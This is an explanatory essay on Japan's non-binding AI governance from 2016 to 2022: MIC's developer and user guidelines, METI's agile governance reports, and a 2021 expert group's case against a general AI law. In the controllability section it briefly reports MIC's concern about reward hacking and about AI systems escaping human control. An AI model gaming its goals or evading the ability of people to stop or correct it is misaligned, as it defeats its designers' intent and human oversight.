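# Japan's non-binding AI guidelines before 2024 and the agile governance model

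## The communications ministry's guidelines for AI developers (2017) and users (2019)

Between 2016 and 2022, two Japanese ministries wrote guidelines on artificial intelligence that companies were not legally required to follow. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which oversees telecommunications, addressed AI developers in 2017 and AI users in 2019. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) addressed how companies handle AI internally in 2021 and 2022. The ministries merged these texts into one guideline in April 2024, according to their overview of the *AI Guidelines for Business* (2024).

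Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning guidelines, principles and standards that are intended to shape conduct but carry no legal penalty. Hard law means binding statutes and regulations that courts or regulators can enforce. MIC's slides on AI governance class guidelines and voluntary commitments as soft law and the European Union's AI Act as hard law. Soft law does not replace existing statutes. A Japanese firm could ignore MIC's guidelines without breaking the law, but it still had to obey the Act on the Protection of Personal Information. MIC's expert panel, the Conference toward AI Network Society, made this point in a footnote to its *AI Utilization Guidelines* (2019).

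The government as a whole also has a statement of AI principles. It regarded AI as the key to "Society 5.0", its name for a society that joins digital systems closely to the physical world for growth and social ends. In March 2019 a government council on innovation strategy adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which are also non-binding. The Conference's *Report 2022* (2022) lists their seven headings:

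- human-centricity
- education and literacy
- privacy protection
- security
- fair competition
- fairness, accountability and transparency
- innovation

The council expected developers and businesses to write and follow their own AI principles, in line with these. MIC had started work on its own principles for an international audience three years earlier.

### From Takamatsu to the 2017 draft

Japan hosted the G7's information and communications ministers at Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April 2016. Sanae Takaichi, then the MIC minister, proposed that the G7 countries lead a discussion on guidelines for AI research and development, and the other ministers agreed. She gave them a one-page handout, MIC's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, with eight principles: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. The models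 were the OECD's existing guidelines on privacy and security.

MIC set up the Conference that October to turn the eight headings into a full text. Senior executives of NTT Data, NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu, Microsoft Japan and Google sat on it with professors of law, economics and engineering. Their subject was "AI networking", the connection of AI systems to the internet and to one another. They were more worried that a fault or loss of control in one connected system could spread quickly to others, across borders, than they were about any single machine.

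MIC's secretariat circulated an issues paper for the draft guidelines on 13 December 2016. The paper suggested ways to give voluntary principles force. Governments could make compliance with the principles a condition of public procurement and research grants. An independent body could certify that AI systems conformed, and the law could then reduce the liability of users who had relied on the certificate. MIC took public comments from 28 December 2016 to 31 January 2017, held an international symposium in March, and released the finished report and draft guidelines on 28 July 2017.

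The draft has nine principles because the Conference added collaboration to the eight from Takamatsu. The wording also changed. The table paraphrases the 2016 handout and the 2017 text side by side, using the English version in Tsuchiya's MIC slides, *Towards AI Network Society* (2018).

| Principle | Handout, April 2016 | Draft, July 2017: developers should |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Absent | Pay attention to whether AI systems can connect and work together |
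| Transparency | Ensure that people can explain and verify the system's behaviour | Pay attention to the verifiability of inputs and outputs and the explainability of judgments |
| Controllability | Ensure that humans can control the system | Pay attention to controllability |
| Safety | Consider the lives and bodies of users and third parties | Consider their lives, bodies and property, where a system acts through actuators (motors and similar parts) |
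| Security | Ensure robustness and dependability | Pay attention to security |
| Privacy | Consider the privacy of users and third parties | The same |
| Ethics | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy | The same |
| User assistance | Consider how the system can help users and give them choices | The same |
| Accountability | Accomplish accountability to users and others | Make efforts to fulfil accountability |

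"Pay attention to" replaced "ensure" in three places, and accountability became something to try to achieve. The December issues paper still used "ensure", so the wording was softened during or after the consultation.

### Controllability, transparency and collaboration

On controllability, the overview of the Conference's *Report 2017* (2017) says developers should try to test the system beforehand through verification (a check of formal consistency) and validation (a check that it does in substance what it should). They should also attend to whether humans, "or other trustworthy AI", can supervise the system effectively and step in, as far as the technology allows. The issues paper lists the possible interventions as stopping, disconnecting and repairing the system.

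That paper also describes more specific risks, including reward hacking, where a system meets its formal goal in a way that defeats the designer's intention, as well as later modification by users and unplanned interactions among many different AIs. For systems with a high or uncertain risk of escaping control, the secretariat suggested experiments in a closed laboratory before any connection to outside networks. One member, the lawyer Yoichiro Itakura, pointed out that an emergency stop can itself cause an accident, so developers also need a procedure for handing control back to a person.

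Under the transparency principle, developers should pay attention to whether a system's inputs and outputs can be verified and its results explained, to a reasonable extent given the technology and its use. The Conference stated that it did not expect developers to disclose algorithms, source code or training data, and it wanted privacy and trade secrets taken into account. For systems that could endanger life or decide something important about a person, the secretariat had earlier suggested requiring developers to make inputs, outputs and communications verifiable, but only to try to do the same for the system's judgment, because deep learning often hides how a system reaches it.

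Collaboration is the most concrete of the three. Developers should:

- cooperate in sharing relevant information
- follow international standards
- use standard data formats and open interfaces and protocols
- license the patents that a standard depends on openly and fairly

The collaboration principle was mainly meant to increase the benefits of networked AI, though the full text of *Report 2017* adds that it would also help different developers' safety measures work together. The secretariat admitted that interoperability is not a problem unique to AI, but it leaned towards listing collaboration first, partly so that anyone who quoted only the first two or three principles would mention a benefit as well as risks.

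### Why a non-binding draft

The full title was "Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions". AI services cross borders through networks, so the Conference wanted developers in different countries to share one set of expectations, and it offered the text as material for the G7 and the OECD to work on. The secretariat had planned the document as an annex to an OECD Council recommendation, which does not legally bind member states. The word "draft" was never dropped, and *Report 2022* still uses the 2017 title.

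Takaichi had proposed a "non-regulatory and non-binding" framework from the start, and the Conference kept to it. It reasoned that AI was developing faster than anyone had predicted and that suitable precautions differed by technology and field. It was also concerned about academic freedom, and that heavy duties could burden developers and favour one technique over another. Participants at the March symposium, who included officials from the United States, Europe and the OECD, broadly agreed that soft law was the right approach.

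The issues paper also called legal regulation premature because AI was in its infancy. This remark appears in the discussion of how AI systems connect with one another, so it is narrower than it looks when quoted alone. The secretariat advised governments to hold off on regulating at least until related harms became markedly more likely, and meanwhile to monitor events and share good practice. It did not specify how likely the harms had to become or who would judge this.

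Because the law would not enforce the principles, developers needed another reason to follow them. Koichi Hori, an engineering professor on the panel, hoped the market would provide one, since users would prefer AI that followed the guidelines and manufacturers would profit by following them. Takehiro Ohya, a law professor, liked the idea in general but warned that relying on people's choices could damage minority interests and human rights. Hitoshi Mitomo, the vice-chair, observed that suppliers held most of the information in the AI market. This complicates Hori's argument, because buyers can reward careful developers only if they can identify them.

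### What the consultation changed

MIC's *Responses to the Main Opinions Submitted* (2017) pairs 18 summarised comments with the Conference's answers. The most basic complaint was about the definition of AI. The Conference had planned to leave the term undefined because researchers disagreed about it, but commenters objected that vague coverage would discourage software development. In response, the Conference defined AI software as software that can change its own outputs or program during use, through learning from data or similar processes. It defined an AI system as any system containing AI software, such as a robot.

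In May 2018 Preferred Networks, a Japanese deep-learning company, argued in its opinion to the council drafting the Social Principles (2018) that the definition covered information systems in general. Its example was the ordinary program that converts typed Japanese syllables into characters and reorders its suggestions based on the user's earlier choices. The wording seems to support this objection. The definition may also be too narrow. The Conference plainly meant to include machine learning, but a model that stops learning once it goes into service arguably does not change itself in use.

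The Conference made some concessions on the burden to developers. Commenters said nobody could guarantee the safety or controllability of a piece of AI software on its own, so the Conference applied the principles to whole systems. It excluded work in closed environments and, after a comment about cloud computing, counted well-secured sandboxes (isolated test environments) as closed. It refused to exempt researchers as a group, because research and development now often overlap. It also refused to exclude autonomous AI, saying the guidelines had to account for future developments.

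One commenter doubted that anyone could be sure of stopping an AI safely, and called the controllability principle unrealistic. The Conference answered that its principles were not standards to comply with, and that developers should do what their technology allowed and then explain what they had done, including the limits of their control. That reply is reasonable, but it makes it hard for a developer to fall short of the principle.

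The largest change concerned certification. JANE, the Japan Association of New Economy, told MIC that third-party certification and pressure on developers to provide information might discourage developers and impede innovation. The official summary includes this point because other respondents expressed similar views. The Conference deleted the certification scheme, explaining that readers might mistake it for a compulsory public system. It also declined to include a "white list" of approved examples and left it to standards bodies to publish recommended models. Certification had been the secretariat's main suggestion for showing buyers which AI met the principles, so deleting it removed much of the mechanism behind Hori's market argument.

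### The 2019 guidelines for users

Several commenters had said that developers could not contain the risks alone, and the Conference agreed. A system that keeps learning after release may behave differently a year later. The Conference published draft principles for users in July 2018 and the full *AI Utilization Guidelines* on 9 August 2019.

The 2019 guidelines use the term "user" broadly and mainly address two groups. AI service providers supply AI services to others as a business, while business users, who include public agencies and non-profit professionals, use AI in their own work. Data providers also have duties under some principles. The guidelines include advice for consumers, but the Conference printed it as reference material and used milder wording, calling actions "desirable" for consumers and "expected" of businesses.

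The ten principles of the 2019 guidelines are proper utilisation, data quality, collaboration, safety, security, privacy, dignity and autonomy, fairness, transparency, and accountability. Controllability and user assistance no longer have their own headings, though much of their content remains in the advice on human judgment, monitoring and shutdown. Fairness became a separate principle, whereas the 2017 guidelines covered discrimination under ethics. Accountability also became more specific. A firm should name who is responsible, give the people affected by a decision a legitimate reason for it, and be able to compensate them where necessary.

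The larger difference is that the Conference expected each firm to pick the principles that matter for its field and purpose, rather than apply all ten, and to decide for itself which measures to take and how far to take them. To help, the Conference divided the use of AI into phases, from planning through building and deployment to operation, and matched the issues to the phases. It described the result as a manual for firms writing their own AI principles under the Social Principles. A firm that both builds and uses AI should read the 2017 draft alongside it.

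### Fairness in practice

Under the fairness principle, service providers, business users and data providers should bear in mind that an AI's judgments may be biased, and take care that the AI does not unjustly discriminate against individuals or groups. The Conference's annex of detailed explanations (2019) gives practical steps for doing this, using recruitment as a recurring example.

The firm starts with its data. The sample should represent the population, and the people who label it may introduce their own prejudices. Deleting the applicants' sex is not enough, because another item in the file may differ so much between men and women that it still indicates an applicant's sex. The firm then identifies the sensitive attribute, chooses a definition of fairness, and adds that definition to the learning algorithm as a constraint. The Conference cautioned that the constraint may reduce accuracy.

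The choice of definition matters a lot. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and past recruiters accepted 30 of the men and 10 of the women. *A* stands for sex, *Y* for the recruiters' decision and *Ŷ* for the algorithm's prediction, with 1 meaning "accept".

- *Unawareness* removes sex from the data and does nothing else.
- *Demographic parity* requires P(*Ŷ*=1 | *A*=man) = P(*Ŷ*=1 | *A*=woman). The algorithm might accept 20 of each.
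- *Equalized odds*, as statisticians normally define it, requires P(*Ŷ*=1 | *Y*=*y*, *A*=man) = P(*Ŷ*=1 | *Y*=*y*, *A*=woman) for both values of *y*. If the algorithm accepts 90% of those the recruiters accepted and 10% of those they rejected, it takes 27 + 7 = 34 men and 9 + 9 = 18 women, and it passes.

The annex also covers fairness between individuals, under which people with similar attributes should receive similar predictions. Its recruitment example loosely describes equalized odds as making the predicted split between men and women match the split in the real data, which here means 30 and 10 again. That is a different test from equalized odds, and a firm that applied it would reproduce any discrimination in its records. Even the standard version of equalized odds treats the recruiters' past decisions as correct.

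Finally, the firm considers whether a person should review the result. The Conference recommended considering human review where prediction is very uncertain, where people need a convincing reason, as in a staff appraisal, or where the training data carry social bias. It also recognized that a reviewer may stop disagreeing with the machine, and suggested deciding in advance which items a human must judge. This advice is useful to a conscientious engineer, but the Conference did not say which definition suits which case, so two firms could treat the same applicants very differently and both claim to have followed the guidelines.

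### Influence on the OECD and G20 principles

The OECD adopted its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence in May 2019. In June the G20, chaired by Japan, adopted AI principles taken from it. The Conference claimed in the *AI Utilization Guidelines* that Japan had led the international debate and made a major contribution to the OECD's first draft.

Decent evidence suggests that Japan helped start the process. The G7 ministers who met in Turin in September 2017 referred in an annex to the debate begun at Takamatsu, and cited MIC's R&D guidelines as an example of the work that followed. MIC and the OECD co-hosted a conference on AI in Paris that October. Saez (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE*, reported that the OECD economist Karine Perset said at a panel two months later that the organisation had begun its international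 dialogue on AI under Japan's leadership. Perset may have been being polite, since MIC was co-hosting the panel, but her account fits the dates. By the Conference's own account, Japanese members of the OECD's expert group, formed in September 2018, also presented the 2017 draft, the 2018 draft principles for users and the Social Principles to their colleagues.

Japan's influence on the content is much harder to establish. The Conference reasoned that because its experts had taken part, the OECD text was consistent with Japan's principles. Consistency is weak evidence of influence, because many groups were proposing similar ideas by early 2017. *Report 2017* describes work by the White House, the engineers' association IEEE, the industry-led Partnership on AI and the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The Conference also said it had drawn on foreign discussions for its own draft. The OECD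 could have taken transparency, safety and accountability from any of these sources. Showing that a particular clause came from Japan would require the expert group's drafts or minutes, and the Conference cited neither. The finished *AI Utilization Guidelines* cannot have shaped either text, since they came out two months after the G20 meeting.

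## The Governance Innovation reports and the agile governance model (2020 to 2022)

While MIC had asked what developers and users of AI should do, METI asked more broadly how a government should make and enforce rules when technology changes faster than the law. In 2019 it set up a Study Group on New Governance Models in Society 5.0, which produced three non-binding reports on digital technology in general. METI later applied their central idea, agile governance, to companies' handling of AI, and an expert group used it to argue against a general AI law.

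### The three reports and their authors

Noriyuki Yanagawa, an economist at the University of Tokyo, chaired the group, and George Shishido, a law professor there, was vice-chair. Hiroki Habuka, a METI official, led the project and was lead author of the 2021 and 2022 reports.

- METI's *Governance Innovation* (2020), released on 13 July 2020, sets out what is wrong with conventional regulation and proposes new roles for government, companies and citizens.
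- METI's *Governance Innovation Ver. 2* (2021), released on 30 July 2021, adds the argument that the goals of governance also change, and introduces the agile governance cycle. Habuka had already presented the model that February to a study group on AI governance, as JDLA (2021), the Japan Deep Learning Association, reported.
- METI's *Agile Governance Update* (2022), released on 8 August 2022, explains how to run the cycle and develops the proposals on liability and punishment. According to METI's announcement of the report, readers had asked for an overview and for more detail on the process.

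The group grew from 13 members in 2020 to 37 in 2022. Most were professors, business lawyers or executives from companies such as NEC. New members by 2022 included the lead counsel of Airbnb Japan and Takehiro Ohya, who had warned MIC's panel about relying on people's choices. The group wanted everyone affected by a technology to help govern it, but its membership lists include nobody from a consumer group or trade union.

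All three reports build on Society 5.0, an idea from the government's 2016 science and technology plan. The plan numbered hunter-gatherer, agrarian, industrial and information societies 1.0 to 4.0. Society 5.0 would come next and rest on "cyber-physical systems", in which sensors collect data, software analyses it, and machines act on the result. METI illustrated the difference with bank lending. In an information society, a computer stores the loan records and a person decides whether to lend, whereas in Society 5.0 the software may itself reject the application.

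### What METI thought was wrong with regulation

Under conventional regulation, as METI described it in 2020, the legislature writes detailed duties for each industry, officials inspect at fixed intervals, and regulators or courts punish violations. METI counted more than 240 Japanese laws of this kind. It thought they suited a slow-changing, mostly physical economy but now had four problems.

The first was that rules fall behind technology. The High Pressure Gas Safety Act required plants to shut down every year for inspection, although sensors can now monitor equipment continuously and detect faults that people miss. Outsiders also struggle to monitor software. Volkswagen's cars contained a program that made their emissions look lower during tests, and it went undetected for about six years.

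Liability is also hard to assign, because Japanese civil and criminal law mostly depends on intent or negligence. METI cited research in which independently designed pricing algorithms, each meant to maximise profit, reacted to one another and pushed prices up. It is difficult to say which designer was at fault, and punishing one would not teach the others what to avoid. Finally, a government cannot enforce its law on another country's territory without that country's consent. In 2022 METI added that ministries organised by industry are badly placed to oversee a service that combines transport, payments and personal data.

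The diagnosis is plausible, but some of the examples support a weaker conclusion than METI drew. Japan had already dealt with the gas plants under the existing Act. Since 2017, plants with approved sensors and risk management have been able to run for up to eight years without stopping. The Volkswagen case shows that inspections can fail, but a firm that would cheat an inspector would presumably also mislead the public in a voluntary disclosure. Yanagawa acknowledged in his 2020 preface that companies had long known more than their regulators, and that international banking rules already assumed this.

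### Where the name came from

METI took the term from the World Economic Forum (WEF), the organisation behind the Davos meetings, which launched an initiative on agile governance in January 2018. The WEF's white paper *Agile Governance* (2018), published on 24 April, defined the term as adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking in which governments are no longer the only participants. "Agile" comes from software development, where teams typically work in rounds of a week to a month and expect the requirements to change. The WEF's *Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020) contrasted this "adapt-and-learn" approach with the older habit of "regulate-and-forget".

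The Forum's definition was about policymaking, but METI extended the idea by wanting companies, markets and communities to run the same cycle as governments. The two organisations were close, and had helped found a technology policy centre in Japan in 2018. Chizuru Suga observed the study group as the centre's head, and by 2022 was running the METI division responsible for the reports.

### The cycle and its two loops

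METI defined governance as designing and running technical, organisational and social systems so as to keep risks at a level acceptable to the people affected while making the benefits as large as possible. Risk means the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. The people affected include bystanders, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of a self-driving car. METI's 2021 report divides the work into six steps:

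1. *Analyse conditions and risks.* The organisation studies the technology, the market and the rules around it, and works out what could go wrong.
2. *Set goals.* It decides which benefits to pursue and how much risk is acceptable. Goals often conflict. Making a system that handles personal data more transparent, for example, can endanger privacy.
3. *Design the system.* "System" covers the technology, the people responsible for it and the rules they follow. METI wanted the design to provide for openness, real choices, participation by those affected, inclusiveness, a proper allocation of responsibility, and remedies for people who suffer harm.
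4. *Operate, monitor and disclose.* The organisation tracks results, with real-time data if possible, and explains its goals, design, risks and results in terms that people can follow. Long terms of service and fragments of source code do not count.
5. *Evaluate.* It checks whether it has met its goals, and redesigns the system if it has not.
6. *Re-analyse.* It checks whether conditions or risks have changed enough that the goals themselves need revising.

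The steps form two loops. The inner loop runs from design through operation to evaluation and back to design, while the goals stay fixed. METI compared it to "plan, do, check, act", a standard method of business improvement. The outer loop returns to the analysis of conditions and may change the goals. It is needed because an organisation can pass every evaluation while pursuing a goal that no longer makes sense. METI extended the standard method by adding the outer loop and the duty to explain oneself to outsiders.

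METI's 2021 report described even human rights as open to changing interpretation, which could have made readers worry about how far the goals might move. In 2022 METI clarified that constitutional values develop slowly, through wide deliberation, and that the fast cycle applies to particular services, such as a drone delivery system.

### An example: IBM's Diversity in Faces

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a data set with images of a million people's faces for use in facial recognition. The photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and some of its users objected that they had never agreed to this use. IBM replied that it had used only photographs under Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a work with fewer copyright restrictions than usual. METI concluded in 2021 that IBM and ordinary users understood the permission differently, and that such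 projects need substantive as well as formal agreement. A footnote in METI's 2022 report adds that even the legal basis was debatable, because the privacy and portrait rights of the people in the pictures could also be at issue.

METI used the case as a warning and did not apply the cycle to it. The next three paragraphs therefore illustrate steps that a company in IBM's position could take, and are not METI's account.

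The company would first list the people affected: the photographers, the people photographed, the researchers who want the data, and the people on whom facial recognition is later used. It might then set the goals of making the data set varied enough to improve accuracy for different groups and using only openly licensed photographs. The design could include a page where people check whether their picture is in the set (technology), an office that handles removal requests (organisation) and terms that forbid researchers from identifying anyone (rules). On release, the company would publish the source of the photographs and the number of removal requests.

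Suppose people then complain that they cannot find their own pictures. The removal system is not working, so the company improves the search page. This is the inner loop, in which the goals stay the same.

Suppose instead that people complain they never expected a holiday photograph to train facial recognition. The goal of using licensed photographs was too weak, so a better search page would not resolve their complaint. In the outer loop, the company would replace that goal with one such as using photographs only of people who knowingly agreed, and would probably have to withdraw the data set and recruit volunteers.

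The example also shows a limit of the model. Other people may have copies of the data by the time the outer loop runs, and METI noted in its discussion of data contracts that data cannot be taken back once it is out. Learning from mistakes works best when they can be reversed, so a release like this one depends almost entirely on getting the first analysis right. The company does that analysis itself, and IBM thought its licences were sufficient.

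### The role left to law

METI still wanted regulation. In his preface to its 2020 report, Shishido wrote that the group was aiming for more than deregulation. It wanted laws that secure human rights, fairness and safety by stating goals. The government would bring people together to write rules, and companies would, in Habuka's description, actively design rules instead of passively following them.

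Goal-based regulation sets a required result and lets those regulated choose how to reach it. A conventional law might specify when a plant must stop for inspection, while a goal-based law would specify how safe the plant must be. METI stressed in 2021 that the legal goals are minimum requirements, separate from the goals that companies set for themselves. It also wanted laws to be organized by function instead of industry, so that the same payment rules could apply to a bank and a taxi app.

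Because a goal such as "safe" can be vague, METI proposed that government and companies write guidelines and technical standards together, with users, engineers and academics taking part. These could come with ready-made software to help firms comply. In some cases the government would certify firms that met the guidelines, an idea that MIC's panel had dropped in 2017 after industry objected. METI admitted that guidelines also go out of date, and that they can hinder innovation if they become binding in practice.

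Every company would then have to "comply and explain", which means describing how it meets its goals, though it could keep trade secrets confidential. The phrase adapts the "comply or explain" rule in Japan's Corporate Governance Code, which requires listed companies to follow each principle or explain why they don't. That rule had produced little explanation. In a 2018 METI survey cited in the ministry's 2022 report, half of the responding companies were thinking of complying as far as possible instead of explaining, and 28% said they complied only formally.

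METI recommended regulatory sandboxes for technologies that existing law does not fit. In a sandbox, a company tests its product with a limited group or for a limited time, and regulators use the results to revise the rules. Japan's scheme began in 2018 and covers all laws, while many foreign schemes cover only finance. It had certified only 13 projects by the end of November 2019.

### Sanctions that reward cooperation

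METI's most ambitious proposals concern what happens after an accident. METI argued that the existing system gives companies the wrong incentives, because a firm that has formally followed the regulations gains little by taking further precautions, and one that fears blame has a reason to hide what happened. METI's 2021 report deals separately with harm that a company could have calculated in advance and harm that it could not.

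Self-driving cars may reduce accidents overall but still crash at some predictable rate. For calculable risks like this, METI favoured strict liability, meaning the company compensates victims whether or not it was at fault. The company can estimate the cost and include it in its prices. Japan's Product Liability Act already imposes strict liability for defective products, but does not apply to data or algorithms.

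Strict liability for harm that nobody could have anticipated might discourage companies from innovating. For such cases, METI proposed a version of deferred prosecution, in which prosecutors suspend a case while a company keeps certain promises. Under the scheme, published in 2022, the company would hand over information, cooperate with the investigation and commit to improving its product and organisation. If it refused or broke its promises, it would face prosecution, large fines and the loss of its certification. Insurance and public funds would help compensate victims. METI also suggested fines based on turnover, much lighter penalties for firms that report their own wrongdoing, and payments to whistleblowers in some fields. Some companies would be worse off under these rules than under existing law.

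The scheme depends on telling calculable risks from genuine uncertainty, which METI conceded would be hard at first. It foresaw possible moral hazard (carelessness by firms that the scheme protects) and regulatory capture (regulators serving the industry they oversee), but expected the distinction to become clearer as cases accumulated. Another difficulty seems to be that the company usually knows most about what was foreseeable, and a company that never looked for a risk can more easily call it unforeseeable. METI's 2021 version partly addresses this by reserving leniency for firms that commit to sufficient precautions in advance.

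### Governance of governance

Somebody also has to decide which problems to leave to law and which to other mechanisms. METI called this choice "governance of governance". The table summarises the options, drawing on METI's 2020 and 2021 reports.

| Mechanism | Suggested use | Weakness that METI recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Minimum goals, and detailed rules for extreme risks | Slow to change and hard to enforce abroad |
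| Companies | Choosing the means and monitoring the results | Conflicts of interest |
| Markets | Rewarding well-governed products | Buyers lack information, and dominant platforms leave them little choice |
| Shared infrastructure | Common functions such as identification and payment | Attachment to existing hardware, and the difficulty of making future systems compatible |
| Social norms | Quick public judgment of conduct, even when it is legal | False information and online attacks |

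Under the agile governance model, whether a technology needs detailed legal rules depends mainly on its risk. METI accepted that nuclear power plants may need such rules and thought that low-risk technologies could often do without any. It suggested certification by neutral experts where ordinary buyers cannot judge a product. Beyond that, it gave little guidance on the cases in between, which include many uses of AI, so the model leaves open whether facial recognition, for example, needs a statute.

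### Objections

METI conceded in 2020 that companies governing themselves have conflicts of interest. It proposed disclosure rules, better incentives and checks that become stricter as the risk increases, from self-assessment to external audit. The reliance on disclosure is in tension with METI's diagnosis of the problem, because if regulators cannot tell from outside how a system behaves, consumers reading the company's explanation are unlikely to do better. METI did suggest that neutral bodies could verify disclosures for users and that authorities could receive live data. The model probably cannot work without such checks, at least where the risks are serious.

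METI's 2022 report describes a former Facebook employee's 2021 accusation that the company put profit ahead of known harms. Facebook's own research had found that 13.5% of teenage girls on Instagram said the service made thoughts of suicide worse. If the accusation is right, Facebook carried out the evaluation step but failed to act on the result, and the public found out only through a leak. METI concluded that whistleblowing systems are important. It also cited studies linking fuller disclosure to higher corporate value, but that correlation does not show that disclosure makes products safer.

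METI also admitted that company rules lack the democratic process behind legislation. It replied in part that the law would still set the minimum goals. But the broader those goals are, the more is decided by the people who write the guidelines and run the companies. In a column in METI's 2021 report, Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor in the group, predicted that soft law would become more dominant than hard law and argued that it would therefore need strong accountability and fair procedures. METI also recommended online participation, citing in 2022 the city of Kakogawa, which had adopted a platform for gathering residents' views on policy. These proposals are sensible, but the cycle itself does not oblige a company to change its goals when the people affected object.

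The objection about cost is an inference from METI's figures, not a published criticism. METI cited a Thomson Reuters count of 56,624 regulatory changes worldwide in 2019, or 217 per working day, as a reason to automate compliance. The count is also an argument against constant revision, because someone at each firm has to read every change, and small firms have few people to do it. METI replied that small firms need only manage risk in proportion to their size and the dangers involved, and that guidelines and shared software would help them. That answer is reasonable for a shop using a standard product, but less reassuring for a ten-person company building a medical system.

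Regulators would also have more work, because they would have to judge whether a company's chosen method reaches the goal rather than check the company against a list of duties. This requires technical staff. METI proposed exchanging staff with the private sector, which would bring in expertise but might increase the risk of regulatory capture. It also hoped that supervision software would reduce the work, but acknowledged in 2021 that full-scale use was still in the future even in finance, the most advanced field.

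## Why an expert group advised against a general AI law in 2021

METI's study group had wanted laws that set goals and let companies choose how to meet them. For AI, that could have meant a short statute supported by guidelines. A second METI panel, the Expert Group on How AI Principles Should Be Implemented, advised against this in *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1*, released on 9 July 2021. It rejected binding rules for AI across all industries, known as horizontal regulation, and recommended a voluntary guideline for companies instead.

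Toshiya Watanabe of the University of Tokyo chaired the group of 19. It included people from NTT Data, Microsoft Japan, Panasonic and the insurer Tokio Marine, along with lawyers and computer scientists. Unlike the study group, it also included the presidents of two consumer organisations. Its brief was not neutral, since the government had asked in its strategy papers for an approach "conducive to the competitiveness of Japanese industry and increased social acceptance".

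No government had adopted a binding general AI law when the group reported. The European Commission had proposed one less than three months earlier, so the group could not study how such a law worked in practice.

### The argument in steps

The expert group reasoned as follows:

1. Laws struggle to keep up with AI, and detailed rules can hinder innovation. Governance should therefore steer companies towards goals.
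2. The goals already exist. The Japanese government and companies share the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, and other countries were moving towards similar principles.
3. Companies cannot turn these goals into daily practice unaided. Members of an industry association had tried to write in-house rules from AI principles, and concluded that they needed a practical guideline in between.
4. Companies, users and experts could write such a guideline together, but enforcing it like a regulation might harm innovation.
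5. The guideline should therefore be non-binding.

The third step is the most convincing because it is based on something companies had tried. The group also noticed that most existing guidance, including MIC's, was organised by principle, which is awkward for managers who have to assign staff and approve projects. Companies new to AI might feel obliged to act on every item in such a document, even if they were meant to pick from it.

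The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which has less support than the others. Companies' need for practical advice is no reason to avoid a law, since a government can publish guidance on a statute. The objection to detailed rules is not a sufficient reason either, because in the study group's model, legislation set the minimum goals and left only the means open. The expert group instead took its goals from the Social Principles, which are non-binding, so neither the goals nor the guideline would bind anyone. Only existing statutes or sector-specific rules would have legal force. The five steps do not rule out a brief law that, for example, requires companies to assess AI systems that could seriously harm people and lets them choose the method.

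### What industry wanted

Much of the expert group's evidence came from a European consultation. In July 2020, the European Commission published a paper setting out options for regulating AI, and companies and trade associations commented on it. The table shows how the group interpreted their comments.

| Commission's option | Industry's response |
|---|---|
| Soft law | Many in favour, often as support for self-regulation |
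| Voluntary labels for AI products | Few in favour; some called labels premature or burdensome |
| Binding rules for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd | Generally favourable, if the rules were clear and not too detailed |
| Binding rules for high-risk uses | Many agreed in theory but wanted a carefully limited scope |
| Binding rules for all uses | None in favour |
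| A combination | Some in favour, because risks differ between uses |

These replies support a narrower conclusion than the group's. Industry opposed binding rules for all AI, but many firms could accept them for high-risk uses. Carmakers and medical device makers did object to new general rules, arguing that their sectors were already strictly regulated.

The group also had some evidence from outside industry. Fourteen EU member states, including France, Spain and Sweden, had called for soft-law solutions in October 2020, which showed that even European governments had not agreed on the need for a law.

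Japanese businesses worried about trade secrets. Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, told the Commission in June 2020 that authorities checking AI before its release should not unduly demand algorithms or details of data sets. JEITA, the electronics industry association, opposed any duty to hand over source code or algorithms. The group sided with them and preferred voluntary explanations, although it acknowledged that the Commission's earlier White Paper had not explicitly mentioned handing over trade secrets. Both associations also asked authorities to limit any disclosure to the minimum and to give reasons for requesting it. These requests are sensible, and a legislature could include them in a law.

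The group also heard that companies selling AI to other businesses differ from those selling to consumers. A supplier may deliver exactly what its customer ordered and have no control over how the customer uses it. Some people cited the EU's voluntary assessment list, which asks whether a system could harm society or democracy. The maker of a component often can't answer that. The problem is common in Japan, where one firm may supply the data, another build the model and a third run the service.

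This is a good reason to vary duties between companies but a weaker reason to avoid binding duties altogether, because a law can distinguish between suppliers and users, as MIC's guidelines did.

### What consumers knew

Evidence about consumers was much more limited. In a 2017 survey by the Fujitsu Research Institute on robots and AI, the most common answer was that respondents still had no specific image of them. Damage from system errors ranked high among their concerns, and they had high expectations for healthcare and automatic translation. The expert group also cited a survey by BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, which found that 21% of consumers either had not heard of AI or did not understand what it was used for, and 43% felt they were not given enough information.

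In July 2020, Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency responded to hopes and worries about AI by publishing a handbook on using it. The expert group thought education would not be enough, because even well-informed consumers depend on companies to disclose the right facts. It concluded that a guideline should encourage companies to disclose them.

The surveys show that people lacked information, but not that they preferred voluntary disclosure to a legal duty. BEUC did not prefer it, since its response to the White Paper called for the Commission's approach to be "revised and broadened" and complained that confining the law to high-risk AI would leave too much unregulated. The expert group reported this criticism in its review of international trends but left it out of its chapter on what Japan should do.

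### Unnecessary "at the moment"

The expert group deemed legally binding horizontal requirements for AI systems unnecessary "at the moment", citing the opinions of industry and the effort to improve consumers' knowledge through the handbook. In its closing remarks, it said that governance should rely mainly on soft law "except for some specific areas".

Cars and medicine were the main examples of those areas. Japan had already revised two road laws to allow vehicles that drive themselves under certain conditions. In medicine, the health ministry said in 2018 that a doctor remains responsible for the final decision even when AI supports the diagnosis. The group wanted the bodies that understood each sector to keep writing its rules.

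If Japan later discussed a horizontal law, the group wanted legislators to weigh benefits as well as risks and to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It gave face recognition as an example. Someone who unlocks a phone with their face knows the phone uses AI and can switch the function off, but people walking past cameras all over a city have no such choice. Even for the cameras, the group suggested considering operational guidelines.

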